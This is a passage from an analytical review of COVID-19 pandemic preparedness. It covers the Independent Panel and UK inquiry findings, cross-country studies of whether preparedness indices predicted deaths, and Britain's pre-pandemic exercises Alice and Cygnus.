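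Some earlier warnings did lead to action. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against likely epidemic diseases, began work in 2017 after Ebola showed that such vaccines were lacking. By 20 January 2020, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases of COVID-19, it was already backing vaccine candidates from Moderna and Oxford University. Vaccines were among the few parts of the response that institutions had prepared for, and among the few that went better than experts expected.

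British ministers had warnings from their own officials as well as from international panels. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, a senior official told him in writing that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk, with a 3% chance each year and up to 750,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case. A 3% annual chance is about 26% over a decade.

The warnings about coronaviruses were less prominent. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness on disease surveillance, told Hallett that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020, but he said this in 2023, with hindsight. Hallett rejected the argument by several government bodies that COVID-19 was a black swan, because SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had already shown what such viruses could do. Her conclusion doesn't depend on Whitworth's estimate. Pandemics had been at the top of the British risk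 register since 2005, so officials failed in how they responded to the warning.

### The first months of 2020

The Panel reconstructed the start of the pandemic almost day by day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan send a sample from an unusual pneumonia patient to a private laboratory |
| 31 December | WHO learns of the outbreak by three separate routes |
| 5 January 2020 | WHO alerts all governments |
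| 11 January | The virus's genetic sequence becomes public |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus passes between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee splits over whether to recommend declaring an emergency; Wuhan goes into lockdown |
| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

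The declaration of 30 January was the highest alert available under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report outbreaks. The Panel believes the outbreak already met the criteria on 22 January. In its summary, it calls the alert system "too slow — and too meek". It puts much of the blame on the regulations, which require step-by-step verification and prioritize avoiding needless limits on trade and travel over acting quickly. The Panel also thinks WHO could have told governments to assume the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise.

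An earlier declaration would have gained eight days, but most governments let more than a month pass after the declaration before they took serious action. The Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". It says governments delayed because many did not understand the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting while the danger was uncertain. But infections can multiply quickly during a delay. If they double every four days, to take an illustrative figure, a four-week delay multiplies them by 128.

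The criticism of how governments responded in February does not rest only on hindsight. On 30 January, WHO's committee said publicly that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. A minority of governments acted at that point, a few of them before they had a single confirmed case. The information was therefore available by the Cambridge tests. Capacity is the harder question, because a government with few diagnostic tests and no large tracing system could not have followed the advice.

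The Panel also says that action in February could have prevented the pandemic. This is much less certain than the claim that early action would have saved many lives in the countries that took it. Preventing the pandemic would have required nearly every country to contain the virus at once, and the Panel mentions unconfirmed evidence that the virus was circulating outside China before the end of 2019.

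In a comparison of 28 countries, China, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam all tried to stop transmission completely. The successful countries found cases quickly, gave people somewhere to isolate and supported them while they isolated. The countries with the worst results delayed, ignored scientific advice and failed to coordinate national and local government. Preparedness scores from before the pandemic did not predict which countries would do well or badly.

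Several of the successful Asian countries had rebuilt their emergency systems after SARS, so earlier preparation probably explains some of what looks like good leadership in 2020. The review also stops in March 2021, and Rietveld and colleagues caution that early success did not guarantee later success.

Hallett points out that more surveillance also brings more false alarms, which can disrupt the economy and make people cynical about the next warning. Countries also have little reason to report an outbreak when doing so is likely to bring lost trade and stigma. The Panel wanted WHO to have the authority to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. It also called for a council of heads of state to keep attention on the threat between emergencies, and for a new treaty within six months. More than five years later,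 *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that governments had finished an eighth round of talks without agreeing on the last part of WHO's Pandemic Agreement.

### Britain's plan for influenza

Hallett concludes that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", although many people in 2019 thought it was among the best-prepared countries in the world. She traces this mistake to how officials assessed risk. For each type of danger, they wrote one *reasonable worst-case scenario*, a version that was severe but still plausible. They wrote two for infectious disease, one for pandemic influenza and one for any other new disease.

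| Year of assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023 the official number of British deaths involving COVID-19 was over 225,000, far from the death toll in either scenario. Officials had based the second scenario on SARS and assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. In the influenza scenario they assumed no countermeasures. As a result, nobody had to work out how to trace contacts during a pandemic.

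The advisory committee behind the SARS scenario had warned that it could not estimate anything beyond an outbreak of that size. Successive risk assessments referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for the plan, never received it, and is not satisfied that it existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the assessments, said that it lacked the capacity to prepare several scenarios for each risk. Planning separately for every possible virus would also be wasteful. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser when the pandemic began, suggested instead that governments build general capabilities and use the scenarios to check whether those would cope. Governments can then test the same laboratories, staff and supplies against a range of scenarios, without needing a new set for each one.

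Officials meant the 2011 national strategy to be adaptable to diseases other than influenza. The strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die, which comes to 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. It also assumed that stopping a new virus would almost certainly be impossible. The aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. *Suppression*, which means reducing infections enough to reverse the spread, does not appear in the strategy.

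Hancock told Hallett that this fatalism did more harm than the choice of influenza over a coronavirus. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that planning for what to do if everything else failed was still sensible. Hancock had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, but his argument is a good one. Even if Britain had planned for a coronavirus, a plan to cope with mass illness would have left it without large-scale testing and tracing. If officials had planned to stop influenza, they would at least have had to ask what they needed to do so.

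Ministers abandoned the strategy soon after the virus arrived and improvised a lockdown. They had no guidelines for one and had not studied its likely side effects. The Treasury had no plan for the economic effects of a pandemic or of the measures against it, and government spending on COVID-19 is estimated to exceed £376 billion. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that no Western treasury he knew of had planned for people to stay at home for months, and that sound public finances mattered more than a contingency plan. Britain did need to be able to borrow, but it would still have helped to know in advance which kinds of support would do the most good.

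Officials had noted in 2018 and again in 2019 that the strategy needed a "refresh". Hallett found that they meant only minor changes.

### Unclear responsibilities and groupthink

The British government assigned each risk to a *lead government department*. The health department was responsible for pandemics but had no authority over borders, schools or the economy. The Cabinet Office could coordinate the other departments but was not responsible for the risk. The boards and committees beneath them were so tangled that people at the hearings called charts of them "spaghetti diagrams". Witnesses defended the system by saying that the people inside it understood it.

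Emma Reed, who had directed emergency preparedness and health protection at the health department since 2018, told Hallett that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. The health service routinely used tracing and isolation in a separate programme for rare, deadly infections, but nobody seriously considered whether that programme could expand to deal with a pandemic. Ministers were not monitoring such threats either, because the government had abolished the cabinet subcommittee that oversaw them.

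Hallett also blames *groupthink*, the tendency of a close group to settle on a shared view without testing it. She found that advisers had too little freedom to disagree and that ministers did not challenge them enough. Sally Davies, chief medical officer until 2019, could not recall any debate about including other diseases in the 2011 strategy.

This is one of Hallett's less secure findings. Experts across the Western world agreed that influenza was the greatest threat, and she accepts that it still is. People can reach the same wrong conclusion independently if they all rely on the same history. If that happened here, giving advisers more freedom to dissent would help less than bringing in people with different experience, such as those who had fought SARS in Asia.

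Hallett makes ten recommendations, which she says will work only in combination. The most important would give each of the four UK governments one cabinet-level committee for emergencies that affect the whole of society, chaired by that government's leader or deputy leader, and put the Cabinet Office in charge instead of the lead departments. Planners would replace the single worst case with a range of scenarios and review a new national strategy at least every three years. Governments would also prepare research studies that are ready to start when an outbreak begins.

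The other recommendations are meant to keep attention on preparedness between emergencies. They include regular reports to the legislatures and a national pandemic exercise every three years, with published findings and an action plan. Outside "red teams" would challenge official advice, and a new independent body would assess readiness. Hallett is cautious about how much these measures can achieve, and agrees with her expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably expect full preparation for an unknown disease on this scale.

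The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked the governments to respond within six months, and she had their replies by January 2025, according to the inquiry's *About this module*. Officials had already added broader disease scenarios to the national risk assessment in 2022. The government had also created a ministerial committee on resilience, but left the health secretary off it.

A later report from the inquiry covers how the four governments made decisions after the virus arrived. NEN's *COVID verdict* (2025) gives the report's conclusion as "too little, too late", which is similar to what the Panel had said about most of the world. The inquiry's final report is due by summer 2027.

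### People who could not follow the advice

The main finding of the PRIME Commission is that even a well-designed measure fails if people cannot comply with it. The National University of Singapore and the medical journal *The Lancet* coordinated the commission, which began work in September 2023 and reported in September 2026 on 20 countries, from Mozambique to the United States. In Cullinan's summary, the commission concluded that many countries relied on technical plans and so left millions of people exposed.

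The reasons were often mundane. People in crowded housing could not isolate, and informal workers could not stop working. When lockdowns cut off daily earnings in Ethiopia, Indonesia, Mozambique, Tanzania and Lebanon, some households went hungry within days. Indonesians without a national identity number could not get vaccinated, Peru's emergency payments did not cover domestic workers, and many older people in Japan could not use the digital systems that carried official information. In the United States, some workers avoided basic care because they feared immigration enforcement. Helena Legido-Quigley, who co-chaired the commission, argues that "systems create vulnerability" and that people are not vulnerable in themselves.

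Age and illness raised the risk of death from COVID-19 everywhere, but planners tended to look only at those factors. Hallett found that most British plans either did not define vulnerable groups or defined them by medical condition alone, without considering poverty, housing or work.

Case studies can show how people were left without help, but not how much this affected the spread of the disease. The Panel cites an analysis of more than 80 countries, which found that restrictions on movement did not reduce cases where informal employment was high. The researchers concluded that stay-at-home orders work only if households have enough income to last through them, workers can do their jobs online, and people trust the government enough to comply.

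The PRIME Commission found that countries with universal health coverage, social protection and trusted institutions did better, and cited New Zealand, South Korea, Finland and Bhutan as examples. These countries differ from others in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one policy. Bhutan is much poorer than the other three, which suggests that wealth was not the whole explanation.

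### Which failures would recur in another emergency

Some of these failures matter only for infectious disease. Testing, tracing, masks and quarantine are no use against an asteroid, and the mistake of planning for influenza cannot recur in the same form. The rule of assuming the worst about transmission also applies only to things that spread. When astronomers find an asteroid that might hit the Earth in thirty years, waiting a few months for better observations does little harm and may show that there is no danger. Rietveld and colleagues expect lessons about viral spread to be little use elsewhere, and look for transferable ones in governance, communication and preparedness.

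Most of the British government's failures belong in this second group. When preparing for a flood or eruption, officials could just as easily plan for only one scenario, assign the work to a department that cannot direct the others, and leave the strategy unrevised for nearly a decade. They could also estimate the deaths without asking how to prevent them. The problem that the PRIME Commission describes, that people may be unable to follow instructions, would also recur. People told to evacuate before a typhoon, for instance, may have no transport or may lose their income if they leave.

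Hallett wrote most of her recommendations for any emergency that affects the whole of society, but her evidence comes almost entirely from one pandemic. Arrangements may be better for other hazards, especially those that recur often enough for officials to practise, but this is less likely for the rarest ones. Rietveld and colleagues note that the world has far more money, knowledge and infrastructure for dealing with pandemics than for other global catastrophes. If governments failed in these ways against the threat they had studied most, they have probably made the same mistakes in preparing for hazards they have barely studied.

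## Whether better-prepared countries had fewer deaths

Researchers have compared death rates across much of the world to find out whether preparation saved lives in general, not only in the countries that inquiries examined. Most measure preparation with a *preparedness index*, a score that rates a country's plans and capacities before a crisis. The Independent Panel reported in 2021 that such scores had not predicted which countries would do well. Later studies have reached different conclusions, partly because many of the countries with the lowest scores have no reliable count of deaths.

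### How the scores work

WHO launched the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) after the West African Ebola epidemic to check whether countries had the capacities that the International Health Regulations require. In countries that volunteer, government staff and visiting experts rate the country from 1 to 5 on indicators in 19 areas, such as laboratories and disease surveillance. WHO designed the scores to find gaps that a national plan can then fill, not to compare countries.

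The *Global Health Security Index* (2019) ranks 195 countries, whether or not they volunteer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, produced it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Analysts use public documents to score each country from 0 to 100 in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating patients, complying with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers wider conditions such as inequality, infrastructure and the effectiveness of government. Analysts who rely on public documents can miss undocumented capacities or give credit for plans that nobody has practised.

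The two scores mostly agree. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.82 between them. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when two things rise together, negative when one falls as the other rises, and close to zero when they have no straight-line relation.

In the 2019 Index the United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. Kavanagh, Stiglitz and colleagues note in *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle* that the American death rate from COVID-19 was more than twice the world average, while Vietnam, Uruguay and Norway ranked lower and did better. A score can be right on average and still be wrong about particular countries, so a few such cases do not discredit it. The early statistics were more worrying, because countries with higher scores tended to report slightly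 more deaths. Haider and colleagues compared the scores with reported deaths per million up to July 2020 and found weak positive correlations, 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the JEE.

### How undercounting and age can reverse the result

This pattern can appear even if preparation saves lives, because rich countries tend to score higher, count their dead more completely and have older populations. Suppose Countries A and B have 10 million people each. At every age, people in low-scoring Country B are twice as likely to die of the virus as people in high-scoring Country A.

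| | Country A (high score) | Country B (low score) |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 8 million | 9.5 million |
| People 65 and over | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| Deaths per 100,000 under 65 | 20 | 40 |
| Deaths per 100,000 at 65 and over | 800 | 1,600 |
| Actual deaths | 1,600 + 16,000 = 17,600 | 3,800 + 8,000 = 11,800 |
| Share of deaths reported | 90% | 20% |
| Reported deaths | 15,840 | 2,360 |

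Country A reported almost seven times as many deaths as the other country. A perfect count of excess deaths would correct the under-reporting, but it would still show about 50% more deaths in Country A, because Country A has four times as many old people.

We can remove the effect of age by applying Country A's death rates to Country B's population. At those rates, Country B would have had 5,900 deaths, with 1,900 among people under 65 and 4,000 among older people. It actually had 11,800, so its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 2. Country A's ratio is 1 by definition. The adjusted figures therefore show that Country B did twice as badly, which the unadjusted figures did not show.

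In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found that countries with higher preparedness scores recorded their deaths more fully. Higher scores were associated with slightly more reported deaths (a ratio of 1.03), but with fewer deaths after the researchers corrected for incomplete records (0.93) and then also for age (0.90).

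The relationship between preparedness and deaths also depends on when it is measured. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared Index scores with death rates in the United Kingdom and the larger countries of the European Union, which all register deaths fairly well. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. A likely reason is that the virus spread first in the well-connected west of the continent and reached much of the east later. The reversal is weaker evidence for the Index than it seems, because income per person predicted excess deaths in these countries just as well.

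### Two corrected analyses with different answers

The largest study to find no benefit from preparedness, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), already corrected for undercounting and age. It covered 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, and analysed how many people caught the virus separately from the share of them who died, known as the *infection-fatality ratio*. A death rate combines the two, but a country might be good at stopping the spread and bad at treating patients, or the reverse. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, modelled both figures, adjusting for unreported deaths.

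They then estimated what each country's outcomes would have been with average values for factors that governments could not quickly change. For infections, these factors included season, altitude, population density and income. For the infection-fatality ratio, they included age, body weight, smoking, air pollution and income. The ratio ranged from about 0.5 deaths per 1,000 infections in Singapore to nearly 17 in Portugal, and age alone explained 47% of that variation between countries.

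Finally, they compared the adjusted outcomes with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time. Neither the JEE, the Index nor any of their components predicted infections or the infection-fatality ratio. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but good adjusted outcomes.

Preparation may still have had an effect. Testing 28 measures will produce some associations by chance, so Bollyky and colleagues set a strict threshold for accepting one. With 177 countries, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.23 to pass, so a score could explain 5% of the variation between countries and still fail. But a score should explain more than that before it guides billions of dollars of spending.

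Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached the opposite conclusion using estimates from the same institute, IHME. They divided its estimate of excess deaths in each of 183 countries by the number the country would have had at American death rates for each age group, as in the invented example. The correlation between Index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before they adjusted for age and −0.39 afterwards. With income held constant, a score 10 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.42 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79.

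Three of the eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which makes the Index, so they had an interest in the result. The paper also reports the test that most weakens this result. The relation between the overall score and deaths disappeared when the authors replaced IHME's death estimates with those of WHO or *The Economist*.

The estimates differ most where records are poorest. In countries with scores below 40, IHME's figures are generally two to three times WHO's. In the invented example, if the estimate for Country B were 5,900 deaths instead of 11,800, its ratio would be 1, the same as Country A's, and preparation would appear to make no difference.

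Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *Economist* models rely too heavily on official counts, which can be far too low. A study in Zambia found that actual COVID-19 deaths were ten times the reported number. They may be right, but for nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia, IHME predicted excess deaths from other characteristics of each country. If those characteristics overlap with what the Index measures, then IHME's method produced part of the correlation between Index scores and deaths. More analysis of the same estimates cannot settle this, so researchers would need better death records or household surveys about deaths.

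Income is the other point of dispute. Four members of Bollyky's team responded in a letter, *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures must properly account for national income* (Dieleman, Murray and colleagues, 2024). An extra $1,000 a year per person changes far more in a poor country than in a rich one. If a study treats every $1,000 as equal, some of the benefit of escaping poverty can look like a benefit of preparedness. Adjusting for the logarithm of income, which compares countries by percentage differences, usually works better.

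Adjusting for income is not entirely satisfactory, however, because laboratories and hospitals cost money, and holding income constant may remove some of the real benefit of having them. But leaving income out would attribute the benefits of rich countries' other advantages to their Index scores.

### Islands and closed borders

A newer study by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, from 2025, deals with some of these criticisms. According to their summary, *The Global Health Security Index*, they used the logarithm of income, controlled for corruption, and took scores from 2019, before the pandemic could influence them. They also analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other countries and territories, because an island can control who enters far more easily.

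Among countries that are not islands, those with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths. After adjustment for age, a score 10 points higher predicted about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000 people in a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000. The model uses the cube root of the death rate to keep a few countries with very high rates from dominating the results. The predicted reduction is therefore larger where the starting rate is higher, at about 43 fewer deaths for a country with 200 per 100,000. Among islands, which averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 compared with 193 elsewhere, scores did not predict deaths.

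This is the best evidence so far in favour of the Index, but it is not independent of Ledesma's. The death figures come from the Global Burden of Disease Study, which IHME also leads, so the same doubts about countries without records apply.

The low death rates on islands suggest that border control worked. A related paper, *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025), identified five governments that openly aimed to keep the virus out or eliminate it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Across 2020 and 2021, these five averaged 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 than in normal times, while the other 188 jurisdictions averaged 167 more.

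There are only five cases, and four of them are islands. The choice of cases also matters. Other researchers had counted Japan, South Korea and Iceland as pursuing elimination, but this team did not. Japan and Iceland still had fewer deaths than normal.

The paper also measured how long each government banned all foreign arrivals. Among islands that imposed a ban, those with longer bans tended to have much lower excess mortality (r = −0.62). Among other countries there was almost no relation (r = −0.13), and starting the ban earlier made no clear difference in either group. The island result is weaker than it looks, partly because the six Pacific countries with the longest bans all have an estimated excess of zero. That is probably an assumption in the model, since real death rates vary from year to year even without a pandemic. When Boyd and colleagues controlled for corruption in the 19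 islands that had data, the effect of the ban also shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Well-run governments may have been better both at closing borders and at everything else that reduced deaths.

Countries that never imposed a total ban had the lowest excess mortality, at 79 per 100,000, compared with 189 for those with shorter bans and 167 for those with longer ones. Fewer than half the countries of western Europe imposed a total ban, and their wealth and health care protected them in other ways, so the comparison does not show that bans increased deaths. Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda also never imposed a total ban, but they quarantined arrivals and had fewer deaths than normal in those two years.

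The evidence supports strict border control as a way for islands to gain time, especially until a vaccine arrives. New Zealand's cumulative deaths stayed below the normal level until April 2023, more than a year after it reopened. The paper found no consistent link between bans and economic growth, which weakens the usual objection that bans harm the economy, though two years of national growth figures would not capture every harm.

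### Trust and corruption

Bollyky's study found that trust and corruption were more strongly associated with infections than measures of health systems were. Countries had fewer infections if more people said that "most people can be trusted", if trust in government was higher, and if there was less corruption. Trust between people explained 16.5% of the variation in infections, and trust in government explained 7.4%. If these associations are causal, the world would have had 40% fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, and 13% fewer if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government.

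Trust could plausibly reduce deaths, because people are more likely to stay at home or accept a vaccine if they believe the official advice and expect their neighbours to follow it too. Among middle-income and rich countries with good access to vaccines, those with more trust vaccinated more people. Surveys in Liberia during the Ebola epidemic, and in Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland during the 2009 influenza pandemic, also found that people who trusted the government were more likely to follow its advice.

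The 40% figure is much less certain than the mechanism. The surveys behind it ran from 2017 to 2021, so in some countries people answered after the pandemic had begun, when a government's success could have raised trust instead of resulting from it. Many countries had no survey. Trust made no difference to the infection-fatality ratio. Ledesma and colleagues found that, after adjusting for income, public confidence in government was still associated with lower mortality, but trust in medical advice was not.

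Countries where people trust each other less also tend to be more unequal and more corrupt, and it is hard to separate the effects of the three with data from fewer than 200 countries. Kavanagh and colleagues argue that inequality is the real cause, and that it predicts the toll of pandemics when preparedness scores do not. An editorial by Shkolnikov (2024) describes a study by Pallari and colleagues that also found higher excess mortality in more unequal countries. But Bollyky's team tested inequality directly and found no significant association with infections or the infection-fatality ratio.

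Such comparisons easily go wrong. Kavanagh's essay, for example, lists Ethiopia among the countries that ranked below the United States but did better. In the data that Boyd's team used, eastern sub-Saharan Africa averaged 286 age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000, while the United States and Canada averaged 69. Ethiopia may have done better than its neighbours, but its official count is poor evidence that it did.

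Even if trust saves lives, governments have less control over it than over a stockpile. Bollyky's team is optimistic, citing the youth leaders, pastors and imams who helped to find Ebola cases in Liberia. Such work can win cooperation during an outbreak. It is unclear whether any policy could raise a whole country's trust to Denmark's level, and the cross-country data don't show how to do it.

### Having a capacity and using it

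The American failure is easier to understand if the Index measures a country's resources rather than how its leaders will use them. The United States had excellent laboratories, but regulations slowed the early distribution of tests, states adopted conflicting measures and officials sent mixed messages. The country ranked 41st out of 57 high-income countries on Ledesma's age-adjusted measure. It also ranked 30th in that group on the Index's risk environment category, a sign of possible trouble that the overall score did not show.

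Stoto and colleagues (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that predicting deaths is the wrong test for these scores, because a country can have a necessary capacity and fail to use it. A government without a laboratory still needs to know that it lacks one, even if other countries use theirs badly. The argument is therefore a reasonable defence of the JEE as a checklist, but a poor one of publishing a ranking, since people may assume that the country at the top is the safest. And if bad results never count against a score, death statistics cannot be used as evidence that it measures the right things.

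The individual indicators support the distinction between having capacity and using it. In Ledesma's data, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with age-adjusted deaths. Correlations were far weaker for the indicators closest to managing an epidemic: −0.11 for the epidemiology workforce, −0.12 for exercising response plans and −0.03 for emergency operations. Either good government matters more than specialised capacity, or the Index measures specialised capacity badly, since documents can show that an emergency centre exists but not whether its staff can run it.

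Comparing parts of one country avoids some of these problems, since American states share a currency, a federal government and similar systems for registering deaths. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) compared two American indices with deaths in three periods of 2020. In the first period, states with higher scores on either index had more reported deaths. In the second, states with higher scores on one of the indices had lower excess mortality. No other associations were significant. These results cast doubt on the indices, though the states may differ too little in preparedness for any effect to show.

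More data would help only up to a point. There are fewer than 200 countries, and they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would, because richer countries tend to score higher and neighbours resemble each other. Requiring good records shrinks the sample further. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) required continuous monthly death counts and covers only 59 countries. This avoids the guesswork in modelled deaths but leaves out most of the places where preparedness is lowest.

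The Independent Panel's *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026) recommends that governments test whether their systems work under pressure, through simulations, stress tests and reviews after real emergencies, rather than check plans on paper. The statistics are a good reason to try this, although nobody has yet shown that countries that do well in such tests later have fewer deaths.

### What the comparisons say about other disasters

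All of these studies measure infections, or deaths during one pandemic, so they offer no direct evidence about storms, eruptions or asteroids. Most of what the scores cover is also specific to disease.

The risk environment is more general, because a government that can carry out its decisions, reach people with information and keep roads and power working would be useful in almost any disaster. The risk environment was also the only Index category that predicted lower mortality with all three sets of death estimates. This result is therefore the best, though modest, statistical support in this literature for all-hazards readiness. Bollyky's team found no association between this category and either of their outcomes, and the category is closely tied to wealth and political history, which no preparedness programme can quickly change.

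Trust could plausibly help with evacuations, because people must leave home when officials tell them to, before they can see the danger. But being an island helps only against hazards that travel with people, and many of the Pacific islands that kept the virus out are exposed to tropical cyclones.

Researchers also could not easily repeat this kind of study for other hazards. COVID-19 reached almost every country within the same two years, which made a worldwide comparison possible. Each typhoon strikes only a few countries, and typhoons vary in strength and place, so it is better to compare storms that hit similar places before and after their governments improved warnings and shelters.

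## What exercises showed before and after the pandemic

Many governments held pandemic exercises before 2020, and several of the problems found in them recurred during COVID-19. In an exercise, officials respond to an invented disaster while the organisers look for gaps in their plans. Exercises test readiness more directly than an index built from documents does, but their findings depend on the format and scenario.

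### What each kind of exercise can test

In a *discussion* or *tabletop exercise*, people talk through what they would do as the organisers give them new information. These exercises are cheap and quickly show whether organisations disagree about what a plan means or who is responsible for it, but they can't show whether anyone could carry out the plan.

In a *command-post exercise*, participants stay in their usual workplaces and communicate in real time by phone, email and meetings. The exercise tests whether information and decisions reach the right people, but the patients and supplies are simulated. Americans call a similar format a *functional exercise*.

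A *full-scale exercise* adds the physical work. Crews drive ambulances, laboratories process samples and volunteers play casualties, which can reveal problems such as masks that do not fit or a warehouse that loads lorries too slowly. These exercises usually cover only a few sites and last a few days because of their cost, so they suit an explosion or a flood better than a pandemic lasting years.

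### Britain's coronavirus exercise

In February 2016, 32 people, mainly from England's health bodies, spent a day in London discussing a hypothetical outbreak of MERS. The scenario in Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) begins with 60 travellers returning from Saudi Arabia. Ten days later, three of them each go to a different hospital with flu-like symptoms. The outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

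The participants agreed on who would be in command and how to treat patients, but not on what to do with people who had been near a patient but felt well. Some wanted compulsory quarantine, perhaps in hotels as in South Korea, while others thought this impractical and doubted it was legal. The group asked for a plan comparing the options, a briefing on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people in 2015, and a way to expand laboratory testing.

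These were the right questions, and they came up four years before the pandemic. But the scenario had only 50 cases, so nobody had to work out how to test or trace millions of people.

Hallett found that the health department never assigned the exercise's 12 actions to anyone, but its most senior official told her that some were partly done and that others, including the South Korean briefing and the quarantine plan, were left unfinished.

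The UK Health Security Agency, which took over Public Health England's work on infectious disease, gives a more favourable account in a letter, *Freedom of Information requests* (2022). According to the letter, Public Health England developed the laboratory test and used it in August 2018, when health workers contained a case of MERS in a traveller who had brought it into the country. Public Health England also published guidance on sampling and on high-risk contacts. Four of the actions, including a training video on protective equipment, were outside its remit, as was any decision to make quarantine compulsory.

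The agency was defending its predecessor's record, but the two accounts are largely consistent. Public Health England did much of what it could do alone, but nobody was responsible for the actions that needed someone else's authority. The health department admitted in September 2020 that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had studied Asian countries sooner.

### Cygnus and the missing first weeks

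Eight months after Alice, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day command-post exercise on pandemic influenza. They came from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the health service, six prisons and eight *local resilience forums*, the groups in which councils, emergency services and health bodies plan together. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. Ministers chaired two of them.

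The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. A vaccine was on order but had not arrived.

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) judged the command structure sound but the country's plans and capacity insufficient for a severe pandemic. The country had no overview of how its plans fitted together, and some of the organisations named in the national strategy no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 influenza pandemic. Local officials doubted that social care could absorb patients discharged to free up hospital beds. Participants also discussed mass burials and rationing treatment with little thought for how the public would react, perhaps because the exercise had no live news coverage.

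The warning about social care was accurate. A senior Welsh official later told Hallett that the sector's lack of capacity had been a matter of life and death in care homes. The scenario's estimate of deaths was also realistic. The official British toll from COVID-19 fell within its range, though those deaths occurred over three years.

Exercise Cygnus's greatest weakness was that it began in week seven of the pandemic, when the virus was already everywhere, so nobody could practise stopping it. Exercise Alice had raised the problem of isolating people, and Cygnus had dealt with a nationwide outbreak. But Hallett found that neither the health department nor Public Health England considered the two together and asked how to stop a new disease from spreading across the country.

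In February 2017, a cabinet subcommittee met to discuss preparedness after the exercise. Ministers wanted officials to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, and to look at "more radical measures" against transmission. Two months later, a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board drew up a work plan that included neither.

The board finished a draft emergency law and some work on handling large numbers of deaths. But it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* reports that the government accepted every recommendation and had "taken forward" actions on all 22, but this can be true even if many of those actions were unfinished.

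Brexit explains only part of the delay, because a senior official had complained in August 2017 that the programme lacked staff and money. Preparing for Brexit also had some benefits. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told Hallett that it had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19, since the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Officials had also increased stocks of critical medicines and learned more about supply chains. Dowden had a reason to defend those decisions, but staff, medicines and knowledge of suppliers are useful in many kinds of emergency.

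### Rehearsals in 2019

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. A City of Chicago (2019) presentation lists two tabletop exercises, a seminar for federal agencies and states, and a four-day functional exercise that also included local governments, companies and charities.

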